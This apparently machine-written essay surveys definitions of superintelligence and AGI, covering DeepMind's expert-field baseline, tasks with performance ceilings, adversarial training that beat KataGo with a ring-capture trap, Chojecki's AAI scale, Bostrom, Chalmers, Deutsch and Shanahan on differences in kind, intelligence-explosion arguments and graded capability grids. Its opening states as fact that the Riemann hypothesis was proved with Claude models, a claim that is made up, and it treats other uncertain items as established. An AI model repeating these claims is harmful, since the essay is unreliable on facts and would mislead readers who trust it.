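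Nobody will run this trial, but past cases can serve as rough substitutes. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude models. The comparison is loose, because the earlier mathematicians never worked as one coordinated team and Alpöge is a person. Still, it suggests that people and AI together can already meet this standard on a few tasks, whereas an ASI would have to meet it alone on nearly all tasks.

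The bar specifies a date because the human baseline rises as people get better tools. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), for example, notes that people can no longer compete with the top Go programs on even terms, but have learned a lot from them. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. No machine could then exceed humans. They judge that experts limited to 2010 technology, which includes supercomputers and search engines but not large language models, could not do this within ten years.

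The choice of 2010 is partly arbitrary, since an earlier date would lower the bar and a later one would raise it. Whatever the date, a machine could beat the experts of that year and still lose to the people of its own time, who would have other AI systems to help them. DeepMind's bar therefore measures how capable a machine is, but not whether it could outcompete the people around it.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that would count a system as an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". The test doesn't require specifying a date or a number of experts. A calculator fails it because a calculator does nothing until somebody decides what to calculate. The best chess programs nearly pass it at chess, since even a grandmaster's advice would seldom improve their moves.

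They reject this test partly because it could set the bar much higher. People who use AI to extend their abilities might still contribute something long after the AI alone could outperform any research field of 2010. This is a good reason to keep the two ideas apart, since a machine may be vastly better than people at nearly everything and still have one weakness that a person can make up for. They also think the test wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete once they could no longer add any useful thinking. In their view, people would be far from obsolete, because somebody would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. This objection applies more to the test's name than to the test itself.

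DeepMind's definitions leave a wide gap between AGI, which matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, which outperforms a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence that falls between the two. They don't name it, because they treat intelligence as a continuum and don't need finer divisions for their purposes.

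A machine that was far better than the best person in every field, but not as good as a large, well-run laboratory, would be a superintelligence by Good's definition and by Bostrom's 1998 definition, but not by DeepMind's. Two people could agree about everything this machine can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, because one compares it with individuals and the other with institutions.

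### Tasks with little room for improvement

Even with an agreed baseline, no machine can greatly exceed people at every task, because some tasks have a ceiling that people already reach or nearly reach. Go on a small nine-by-nine board may be close to this point. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a much larger analysis of the game's openings, in which most of the lines previously rated as draws kept that rating, though the ratings of some other variations changed a lot. If perfect play leads to a draw, as in noughts and crosses, a machine can outdo people only by making fewer mistakes and steering opponents into positions where they are likely to go wrong.

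Chance and missing information limit other tasks. Suppose there is a 70% chance of rain on each of many days, and nothing anyone could measure would improve on that figure. One way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The best possible forecaster says 70% every day and scores

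0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

A fairly good human forecaster who says 60% every day scores 0.22, where lower is better. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to do better than 0.21. It would take about 340 such days for the difference of 0.01 to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Being superhuman at this task can only mean getting closer to the best possible forecast.

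Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any ASI, including the speed of light, problems that take too much computation to solve, and imprecise measurements. They also mention that some processes unfold in real time, which makes their own speed requirement hard to meet. If doctors want to know how patients are doing ten years after an operation, and nobody can simulate the answer accurately enough, the study takes ten years. A machine might design a better study or learn more from the results, but it couldn't finish in a tenth of the time. Either tasks like this have to count among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows, or the speed requirement has to exclude time spent waiting.

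Success at some tasks depends on what people like. A machine is better than people at writing jokes if audiences laugh more at its jokes, but a machine that is funnier than human writers to teenagers in Seoul might not be funnier to pensioners in Leeds. Some audiences may also laugh less once they know a machine wrote the joke. Superiority at such tasks therefore has to mean that particular people prefer the machine's work under particular conditions.

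Other tasks depend on who does them. A machine might write a fairer and clearer judgment than any judge, but it would have no legal force unless the law gave the machine that authority. The machine could write a moving apology for something your brother did, but it couldn't apologise in his place. These limits come from standing, the position that makes an act count, and more intelligence wouldn't remove them. It makes sense for a definition of superintelligence to compare only the thinking involved, such as how well the judgment deals with the evidence.

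Yudkowsky's scheme already covers solved games, because it requires only optimal play where nothing better is possible. One could extend it to forecasting by measuring how close a system gets to the best forecast the information allows. But in most fields nobody knows what the best possible performance is, so it is hard to tell whether a task has a true limit or people have just stopped improving at it.

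### How amateur tactics beat a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, which seems the safest example of superhuman AI because the game has a clear winner and the machines are far ahead, a program can have a weakness that an opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues found one in KataGo by training a second program, an adversary, through repeated games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could check what KataGo would do in any position but couldn't see its internal settings. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

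The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo took ten million search steps per move. Yet it loses even to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports a theory from KataGo's creator, David Wu. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points next to it, and Wu suspects that KataGo learned a way of counting these points that works for branching groups but fails for rings. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

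These results form a circle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, the professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Head-to-head results therefore can't rank all four.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One was to train the program on examples of the trap, as KataGo's developers had already done. Another was to alternate between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. New adversaries found variations of the trap that still worked against both.

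| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. That program also lost to the ring trap, so the old design wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots. The defences helped somewhat, since finding a successful attack took more computing power than it had against the undefended program, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. KataGo released a very strong new network in April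 2026, and the published attacks don't show whether it has the same weakness.

### Average or worst case?

KataGo is superhuman if judged by its average results against people who play ordinary Go, but the versions that Wang and Tseng attacked were not if judged by the worst case, their results against whichever opponent is best at exploiting their weaknesses.

The worst-case test is arguably unfair to machines. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas a professional who lost to a strange trick would study the game and avoid it next time. Nobody can play a million games against a professional while keeping them from learning, so we don't know what weaknesses such an attack would find in people. Tseng and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a standard they call "human robust", which requires that a program never make a game-losing blunder that a human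 wouldn't make. KataGo failed even this test, because people can easily teach a novice how to defend against the ring trap. An amateur watching the game could have saved KataGo with a warning, so KataGo also failed the human obsolescence test against this opponent.

Majumdar gives a formal version of the difference, using a system's average score and a second measure, the score it reaches or exceeds on all but a small share of tasks, δ. Suppose a machine scores 0.99 on 97 tasks in a hundred and 0 on the other three, while a person scores 0.8 on all of them. The machine has the higher average, 0.96 to 0.8. It also scores higher on the second measure if δ is 5%, by 0.99 to 0.8, because its three failures fall within the allowance, but if δ is 1% they exceed it and the machine's score drops to 0.

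How much a system's average performance matters depends on whether anyone is looking for its weaknesses. Patients don't choose their symptoms to fool the doctor, so a hospital might reasonably care most about the average, as long as the rare failures aren't catastrophic. But fraudsters who find a weakness in a bank's fraud detector will use it every day. A system could therefore be superhuman at medicine and subhuman at detecting fraud, even if its error rate on ordinary cases were the same in both. DeepMind's standard requires an ASI to outperform people "reliably", which suggests more than a good average, but Genewein and colleagues don't specify how often it may fail or whether its opponents may practise against it.

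### A formula for superhuman

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn these choices into numbers. The scale runs from AAI-0, which is fixed automation, to AAI-5, which is superintelligence. Chojecki divides tasks into families, such as programming or planning, and has the machine and teams of human experts do the same tasks under the same limits on price and equipment. For each family, the margin is

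m = (machine's average score − experts' average score) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores from task to task. The machine is superhuman in a family if m reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families where this happens, and AAI-5 requires at least 95%.

This is much more specific than "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all", but the margin doesn't measure how far ahead the machine is, because the formula divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the machine leads by 0.01 on average, and s is 0.1.

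| Tasks in the family | Standard error | Margin, m | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | no |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2 | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | yes |

The machine is equally good in every row. A large m means we can be confident the machine is ahead, even if the lead is tiny. Dividing by s alone would give 0.1 in all three rows. That measures the lead itself, but someone would still have to decide how big a lead counts as superhuman.

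The coverage rule is also inconsistent. It sets the requirement at 95% of families but adds that the margin must reach the threshold in every family, which makes the real requirement 100%. Chojecki notes this and keeps the 95% "as a reminder", yet a later proof in the paper assumes that 95% is enough. The difference matters for tasks with a maximum score. If one family consists of noughts and crosses, and both the machine and the experts play perfectly, the lead and the standard error are both zero, so the margin is undefined. Every machine would then fail a 100% requirement, but some could still meet a 95% one.

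Chojecki's baseline is a set of expert teams "or best-in-class automated baselines", so a system may be compared with another machine. If two laboratories built equally good systems and each had to beat the other, neither would qualify, even if both were far better than any group of people. Whoever runs the test also chooses the families, the tasks and the thresholds. Chojecki requires testers to publish the thresholds in advance, which stops them from changing the thresholds to suit the results but doesn't make one choice more correct than another.

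AAI-5 also includes conditions that have little to do with outperforming people. The machine has to keep improving without a marked slowdown, score at least 0.9 for coordinating several agents and for doing tasks cheaply, and regularly revise itself or add new tools. A machine that far outperformed every team of experts at every task would be a superintelligence by Good's and Bostrom's definitions, but it would not meet the conditions for AAI-5 if it had stopped revising itself and adding tools.

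## Is superintelligence different in kind from general AI, or only further along?

A machine that far outperforms people might think in ways that no human-level mind can, or it might do familiar kinds of thinking with more speed, memory and help. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum that extends past AGI. On that view, people can draw the line between general AI and superintelligence wherever they find it useful, as they do between hills and mountains. If the two differed in kind, people would have to discover where the line falls.

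Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and philosophy, has proposed a test for a difference in kind. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he counts a machine as having significantly greater cognitive sophistication than a person only if making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous would not be enough to produce it.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

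The first two forms fail Shanahan's test because one is defined by greater speed and the other by greater numbers. Only quality superintelligence is clearly meant to differ in kind, and its definition barely specifies how. Bostrom explains it by pointing out that chimpanzees would still have no space programme if they thought faster or were more numerous. Similarly, some people of normal intelligence can't recognise faces or follow a tune because they lack one specific ability that most people have. All humans may lack other such abilities, and a mind that had them might find us limited in a similar way.

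Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms could eventually invent the technology to build the other two. If so, the distinction between them matters less in the long run.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a different sequence in 2010. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at human level or above, "AI+" for machine intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machine intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, and that it will lead to AI+ and then to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

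Chalmers describes AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The comparison suggests a different kind of mind, but he reaches AI++ by repeating one small step, in which each system builds a slightly better one, and nothing in the argument marks a point where the kind changes. The comparison also requires a single scale on which a mouse, a genius and a machine can all be placed, with meaningful distances between them. Shanahan borrows the term AI+ but deliberately relies less on such a scale.

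### Is there anything we couldn't understand?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be superior to ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument starts with computers. A simple calculator can do only certain calculations, but once a machine can run any program, further improvements add only speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds have a similar threshold, that people have crossed it, and that there is no higher one. A person with enough time and storage could therefore work through anything a superintelligent machine thinks, and ordinary computers can supply much of both. He thinks that claiming some truths would still be beyond us amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is close to believing in the supernatural.

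This explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans well. Chimpanzees are below the threshold and we are above it, so that gap is not evidence of another one above us.

But Deutsch also has to assume that the human mind can already produce and grasp every possible explanation. Being universal in the way that computers are isn't enough, since a laptop is universal in that sense too. The evidence for his assumption is the history of science, but past successes can't show that there is no limit to what people can explain.

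Some critics also argue that the "super" in "superintelligence" describes a machine's equipment and not its intelligence. When researchers explain why machines will surpass us, they mention fast chips, huge memories and instant sharing of knowledge, which the critics regard as better resources for the same sort of thinking. The critics are right about most of these advantages, but it doesn't follow that machines could never have any other kind. They also claim that an output nobody could ever explain to us would be noise. That is too strong, because people can often tell that an answer is good without understanding it, as when a Go program plays a baffling move and wins.

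Deutsch's phrase "given enough time" can also mean far longer than a human lifetime. Suppose a machine takes a thousand trillion elementary steps in one second of thought. A person working through them at one step per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. In 2016 three computer scientists produced a 200-terabyte proof about whole-number right triangles. Anyone with some training could check any single line, but reading the whole proof at 1,000 characters a minute would take about 380,000 years.

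Deutsch could answer that such a proof verifies a fact without explaining it, and that the computer understood nothing that we don't. That seems right for this proof. His view would be harder to defend if some explanations made sense only to a mind that could consider thousands of parts at once. Nobody knows whether important explanations like that exist, or whether every good one can be broken into pieces small enough for people to understand.

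Understanding an idea is also easier than discovering it. Millions of students have understood relativity, but hardly any of them would have discovered it. Even if Deutsch is right that we could understand everything a superintelligence explained to us, it could make discoveries in a week that we would never have made. For most practical purposes, that would matter more than whether we could understand them afterwards.

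### Minds with missing concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn rejects Deutsch's premise. In a passage that Shanahan quotes, McGinn says that our "very cognitive constitution" stops us from understanding how the brain gives rise to consciousness. He thinks a natural link exists, but that we can't form the concept we would need to understand it. His evidence is that philosophers keep returning to the same few unsatisfactory theories. This only weakly supports a permanent limit, because people also fail for centuries at problems that are hard but solvable.

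Shanahan agrees that the human mind has a limitation here but describes it differently. In his account, a non-reflective creature, such as an infant or most animals, can't tell how things seem from how they are. A pre-reflective one can, so it can test hypotheses and find out that it was wrong. A reflective one also wonders whether everything it experiences might be an illusion, which leads it into puzzles about mind and body that no experiment can settle. Shanahan thinks we get stuck because we can't stop believing these puzzles have a definite answer. A machine without our biological heritage might be post-reflective, meaning that it would understand the puzzles fully but no longer feel any division between itself and the world that needed explaining.

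The lower end of this sequence is the most convincing example of a difference in kind. A creature that can't distinguish appearance from reality can't ask whether it has been deceived, and running its brain a thousand times faster would not enable it to. So the idea of a qualitatively superior mind makes sense, and the human mind is an example compared with such a creature's.

The upper end is less persuasive. Shanahan finds hints of the post-reflective condition in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and in Zen Buddhism, and he admits that it may be rash to insist that no human could reach it. If a few people have reached it, it isn't beyond the human mind. It also isn't obvious what a post-reflective machine would do better. It might no longer be puzzled by consciousness and still be mediocre at chemistry. It would then differ from us in kind without being a superintelligence by Bostrom's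 definition. A machine could also be far better than us at everything useful and still be as confused about the mind as we are.

### What computers can do that brains can't

According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have several advantages that grow as computers improve. They can take in and produce information quickly, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. Developers can make them think faster by adding computing power, although the returns may diminish. Their working memory can be far larger than a human's. They can move from one machine to another, so they needn't be lost when their hardware fails. Anyone with enough computers can copy them exactly, including everything they remember, and the copies can pool what they learn.

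Speed and memory are plainly matters of degree. Copying and sharing are stranger, because people have no version of them at all. A surgeon's apprentice spends years acquiring what the surgeon knows and never gets all of it. If one AI system spent a year learning a trade, a million copies could have the skill the next morning. If a thousand copies each spent a year in a different hospital, every one of them might end up with something close to a thousand years of experience. (Only something close, because watching a recording of somebody else's decisions can leave out what a learner needs in order to make good decisions itself.)

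This would change an economy more than most differences in kind would, yet it fails Shanahan's test because the copies are only more numerous and better informed. The test may be too strict for practical use. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, and find it "hard to argue" that this wouldn't be the step from AGI to ASI. Their ASI therefore doesn't require any individual mind to be better than ours in kind.

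The report also discusses a reason to think that no difference in kind would appear. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, has proposed an "abstraction barrier": systems trained mainly on human writing may recombine human concepts without ever forming fundamentally new ones. The report considers it highly improbable that a modern model, trained on just as much text but only pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity. If Lerchner is right, an AI could be superhuman only in speed and memory, although a large group of AIs might still exceed any group of people.

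The thought experiment is a little unfair, because no person who had read only pre-Newtonian science could have reached relativity alone either. Getting there took about two centuries, many people and many measuring instruments. A fairer test would let the model use telescopes and work with others. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the question, because people had already stated those problems in human concepts.

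The report takes the opposite worry, that digital minds have too much bandwidth, from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can say only a few words a second, so they have to compress what they know into concepts. A machine that could send everything it knows might never need to form concepts in this way.

### A hundred thousand fast copies

Speed and numbers could greatly increase how much work AI does without any new kind of thinking. Suppose an AI system is exactly as good as a human expert but thinks 20 times as fast. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and the machine can work all 8,760, so each copy does about 88 years of human work in a year. A hundred thousand copies would do about 8.8 million years of human work in a year, close to the output of all the full-time researchers worldwide, of whom UNESCO counted about 8.9 million in 2018.

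Now give these copies a project that would take 20,000 human experts ten years, a group of the size that DeepMind uses as its baseline. Let E be the years spent waiting for experiments, S the years of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and P the amount of work, in person-years, that people can divide among themselves. With n copies that each work k times as fast as a person, the project takes

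T = E + S/k + P/(n × k) years.

Suppose the ten years consist of three years of waiting, two of step-by-step reasoning and five of divisible work, so P is 5 × 20,000 = 100,000.

| Part of the project | 20,000 experts | 100,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible work | 5 years | 4 days | 10 hours |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 8 days | 8 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
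| Total | 10 years | 3 years, 12 days | 3 years, 9 days |

The copies do all the thinking roughly 200 times as fast as the experts, but the project still takes about a third as long. Adding another 900,000 copies saves less than four days. DeepMind suggests that an ASI should be about ten times faster than the experts, but no number of copies could reach that speed on this project.

More money can shorten the waiting. Suppose a laboratory needs six half-year trials in a row, and each has two possible results that call for different next trials. It could run all 63 trials that might be needed (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) at once and finish in half a year instead of three years, at about ten times the cost. With ten possible results per trial, it would have to run 111,111 trials.

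Better judgement would shorten the project with fewer resources. A scientist who could correctly guess the results of four of the six trials would wait only one year, and the whole project would take about a year and 12 days. Speed and numbers can't easily replace this kind of quality. It needn't be a difference in kind, though, since good human scientists already choose better experiments than bad scientists do.

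The laws of physics also restrict very fast minds. A message takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. To a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours, this would feel like more than 18 hours. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter points out that an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence. If everyone in a simulated world sped up together, they would experience progress at a normal pace and notice only that the world outside seemed to have slowed down.

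Some problems also grow too quickly for extra speed to help much. A search through every combination of yes-or-no choices takes twice as long with each added choice, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. But such limits often concern the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and shortcuts work well on many problems people actually have.

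### Does self-improvement mark the boundary?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion offers a more natural line between general AI and superintelligence than any score does. There might be a critical level of capability above which AI progress no longer depends on people because each advance helps produce the next. Superintelligence would be any AI above that level.

Self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion, because growth depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose a machine improves itself and doubles its ability in a year. If each further doubling takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years. This is called hyperbolic growth. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, which is fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time. If each doubling takes twice as long as the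 last, ten doublings take 1,023 years.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to expect something closer to the slow case. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Research has bottlenecks, so speeding up one part soon leaves another limiting the pace. Physical limits eventually stop hardware growth. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear improvements in performance, for example at chess. He thinks an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

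The first objection has a good reply. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate. Training that many people took decades. If the researchers are AI systems, a company could run 18 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

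If chips doubled in power about 20 times over the period, each doubling made the next one need roughly 16% more researchers. But twice the computing power would run twice as many artificial researchers, so on these numbers the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty of the research. The calculation leaves out the factories and experiments that chips also need, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still holds. Genewein and colleagues accept that waiting for experiments and manufacturing would slow the process. They expect this kind of growth to plateau eventually, but say nobody knows at what level.

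Thorstad's point about linear improvement depends on the unit. Chess ratings tend to rise by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of computing power. But the rating system is built so that a lead of 400 points makes the stronger player's expected score ten times the weaker player's, and a lead of 800 makes it a hundred times, so progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in that ratio. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, the question of whether intelligence would explode has no single answer. Chalmers's argument can avoid this problem because it works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as skill at AI research, provided that other important abilities improve along with it.

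That proviso also makes self-improvement a weak boundary. A system could be good enough at AI research to improve its successors and still be unable to negotiate, teach or run a hospital. It would have crossed Good's boundary without being a superintelligence. The boundary may not be sharp either. Weak forms of self-improvement already exist, such as when AI helps to write research code, design chips or produce training data, and people's share of the work could shrink gradually.

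An intelligence explosion could still make the boundary between general AI and superintelligence look sharper. Birds and crocodiles are easy to tell apart because the animals that once linked them are extinct. Similarly, if machines went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, very few systems would ever fall in between, and it would be easy to classify any given machine. If that took thirty years, there would be thousands of intermediate systems and constant arguments about how to classify them.

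### Does general AI have to come first?

The names of the tiers imply an order, and so does Chalmers's sequence. The definitions DeepMind uses nearly guarantee it, since a system that improves gradually will match the median person on most tasks before it outperforms whole research fields on virtually all of them. But this makes general AI a point that systems pass rather than a distinct type of system. Genewein and colleagues make the same point when they write that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks", because current models already are.

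Schneider's term "savant system" describes many of the systems on either side of that point. Human savants combine an extraordinary gift, such as naming the weekday of any date in history, with serious disabilities. A system that designed drugs and computer chips superbly but couldn't follow an ordinary conversation might change the world without being general AI.

AI development could also skip the middle tier. A savant system, brilliant at AI research but poor at most other things, could in principle design a superintelligence before any machine had reached about human level across the board.

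*The gathering swarm* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, suggests a third possibility, that AGI might emerge from many interacting agents, each specialised in narrow tasks. The group would then be general, though no individual agent would be. If each agent were far better than people at its own tasks, the group could be superhuman from the start, without passing through the human level. But it would have to divide up unfamiliar problems correctly, and whatever part of the system did the dividing would need a fairly broad understanding of its own.

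### One mind or many?

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, apply the same idea to advanced AI generally. They argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They also say that a well-organised group can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", since it combines several models with tools and stored memories, and the combination changes with the situation.

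*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, makes the stronger claim that the idea of one titanic mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. The paper also reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in something like an internal debate, in which different voices question and correct one another, and that encouraging this debate makes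 the models more accurate.

The history is suggestive, but it concerns animals whose brains couldn't grow at will, merge or copy themselves. They could get much smarter within a few generations only by working in groups. Machines have other ways to get smarter, so the past is a poor guide to which one they will take. The debates inside reasoning models show that good reasoning can resemble a conversation, but each debate takes place within a single model, so a future system could still be one very large model that reasons this way internally.

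How much a group adds depends on how different its members are. Suppose 101 advisers each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the advisers are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single adviser. A thousand identical copies of KataGo would all have fallen for the same trap. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain by working together. They say the gains in today's groups often come from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

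If advanced AI turns out to be collective, it will be harder to say what the tiers classify. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, but his later book made collective superintelligence one of the three main forms. DeepMind allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. One observer might examine a single agent in such a network and find general AI at about human level, while another might examine the whole network and find a superintelligence, even if they agreed on everything the network could do.

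Evans and colleagues expect people to belong to these networks too, with one person directing many agents or many people sharing one. They doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning even now, since human intelligence is already a property of groups. A network of this sort might cure diseases that no laboratory had been able to cure, but people would have contributed to that success, and the machines might be much less capable if tested without them.

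## Would graded levels or ability profiles classify AI systems better?

The three tiers have no category for a system that is broad but weak. They also don't fit well with a system like GPT-6 Astra, which is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Some researchers have responded by grading breadth and level of ability separately. Others publish an ability profile, a list of scores for separate abilities, and let readers draw their own conclusions about the system.

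### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents the best-known grid for classifying AI systems. It sorts them by performance, which has six levels, and by generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | a calculator | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
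| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none in 2023 |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | superintelligence (none in 2023) |

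(The paper's fifth version renames Level 4 "Exceptional".)

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids using the median adult as the benchmark for skills most adults lack, such as reading a chest X-ray. Broad but weak systems, which previously lacked a name, are called Emerging AGI.

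On this grid, some arguments about whether AGI has arrived become arguments about which row counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI, many older definitions at Competent AGI, and OpenAI's charter nearer to Virtuoso AGI. The bottom row is inconsistent with the others because it sorts systems by technology instead of performance. A calculator is at Level 0 because it isn't AI, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic.

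Superintelligence occupies a single cell of the grid, where the general column meets the superhuman row. A system belongs there if it outperforms every human at most of a wide range of tasks, even by a tiny margin. This definition is much easier to satisfy than DeepMind's 2026 standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts, though Shane Legg helped to write both.

A system's overall rating is the highest level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or how many count as "most". They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

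Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. AI can be a tool that people fully control, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people may still choose less. A learner driver, for example, needs a car that doesn't drive itself, however good self-driving cars become. In 2023 they thought autonomous personal assistants would probably require Virtuoso AGI. Astra can already book a tennis court, though it is hard to call it a virtuoso at most tasks. A system's autonomy doesn't always match its level, which supports keeping the two scales separate.

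### Breadth by degrees

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth. It counts both a Go program and a self-driving car as narrow, though driving involves recognising objects, planning a route and balancing safety against speed. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything. An agent at G.1 masters one task, such as a game. At G.2 it masters a family of related tasks, and at G.3 several families that call on different abilities. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

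They also rate agents on autonomy, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and efficacy, which is how much it can change its surroundings. They give efficacy more weight in the physical world than in a simulation.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
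| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on every other measure. A regulator who ranked systems only from narrow to general would give the chatbot more attention than the car, even though the car is a two-tonne vehicle that can injure people.

None of the four scales measures how well a system does its tasks, beyond requiring that it succeed. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore get the same score for generality, although Claude was the better model. The generality scale also stops at the full range of human tasks, so a machine that did all of them about as well as an ordinary professional and one that did all of them far better than anyone alive would both be G.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales improve on the distinction between narrow and general AI but cannot separate general AI from superintelligence.

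### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. It tests for ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI.

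| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

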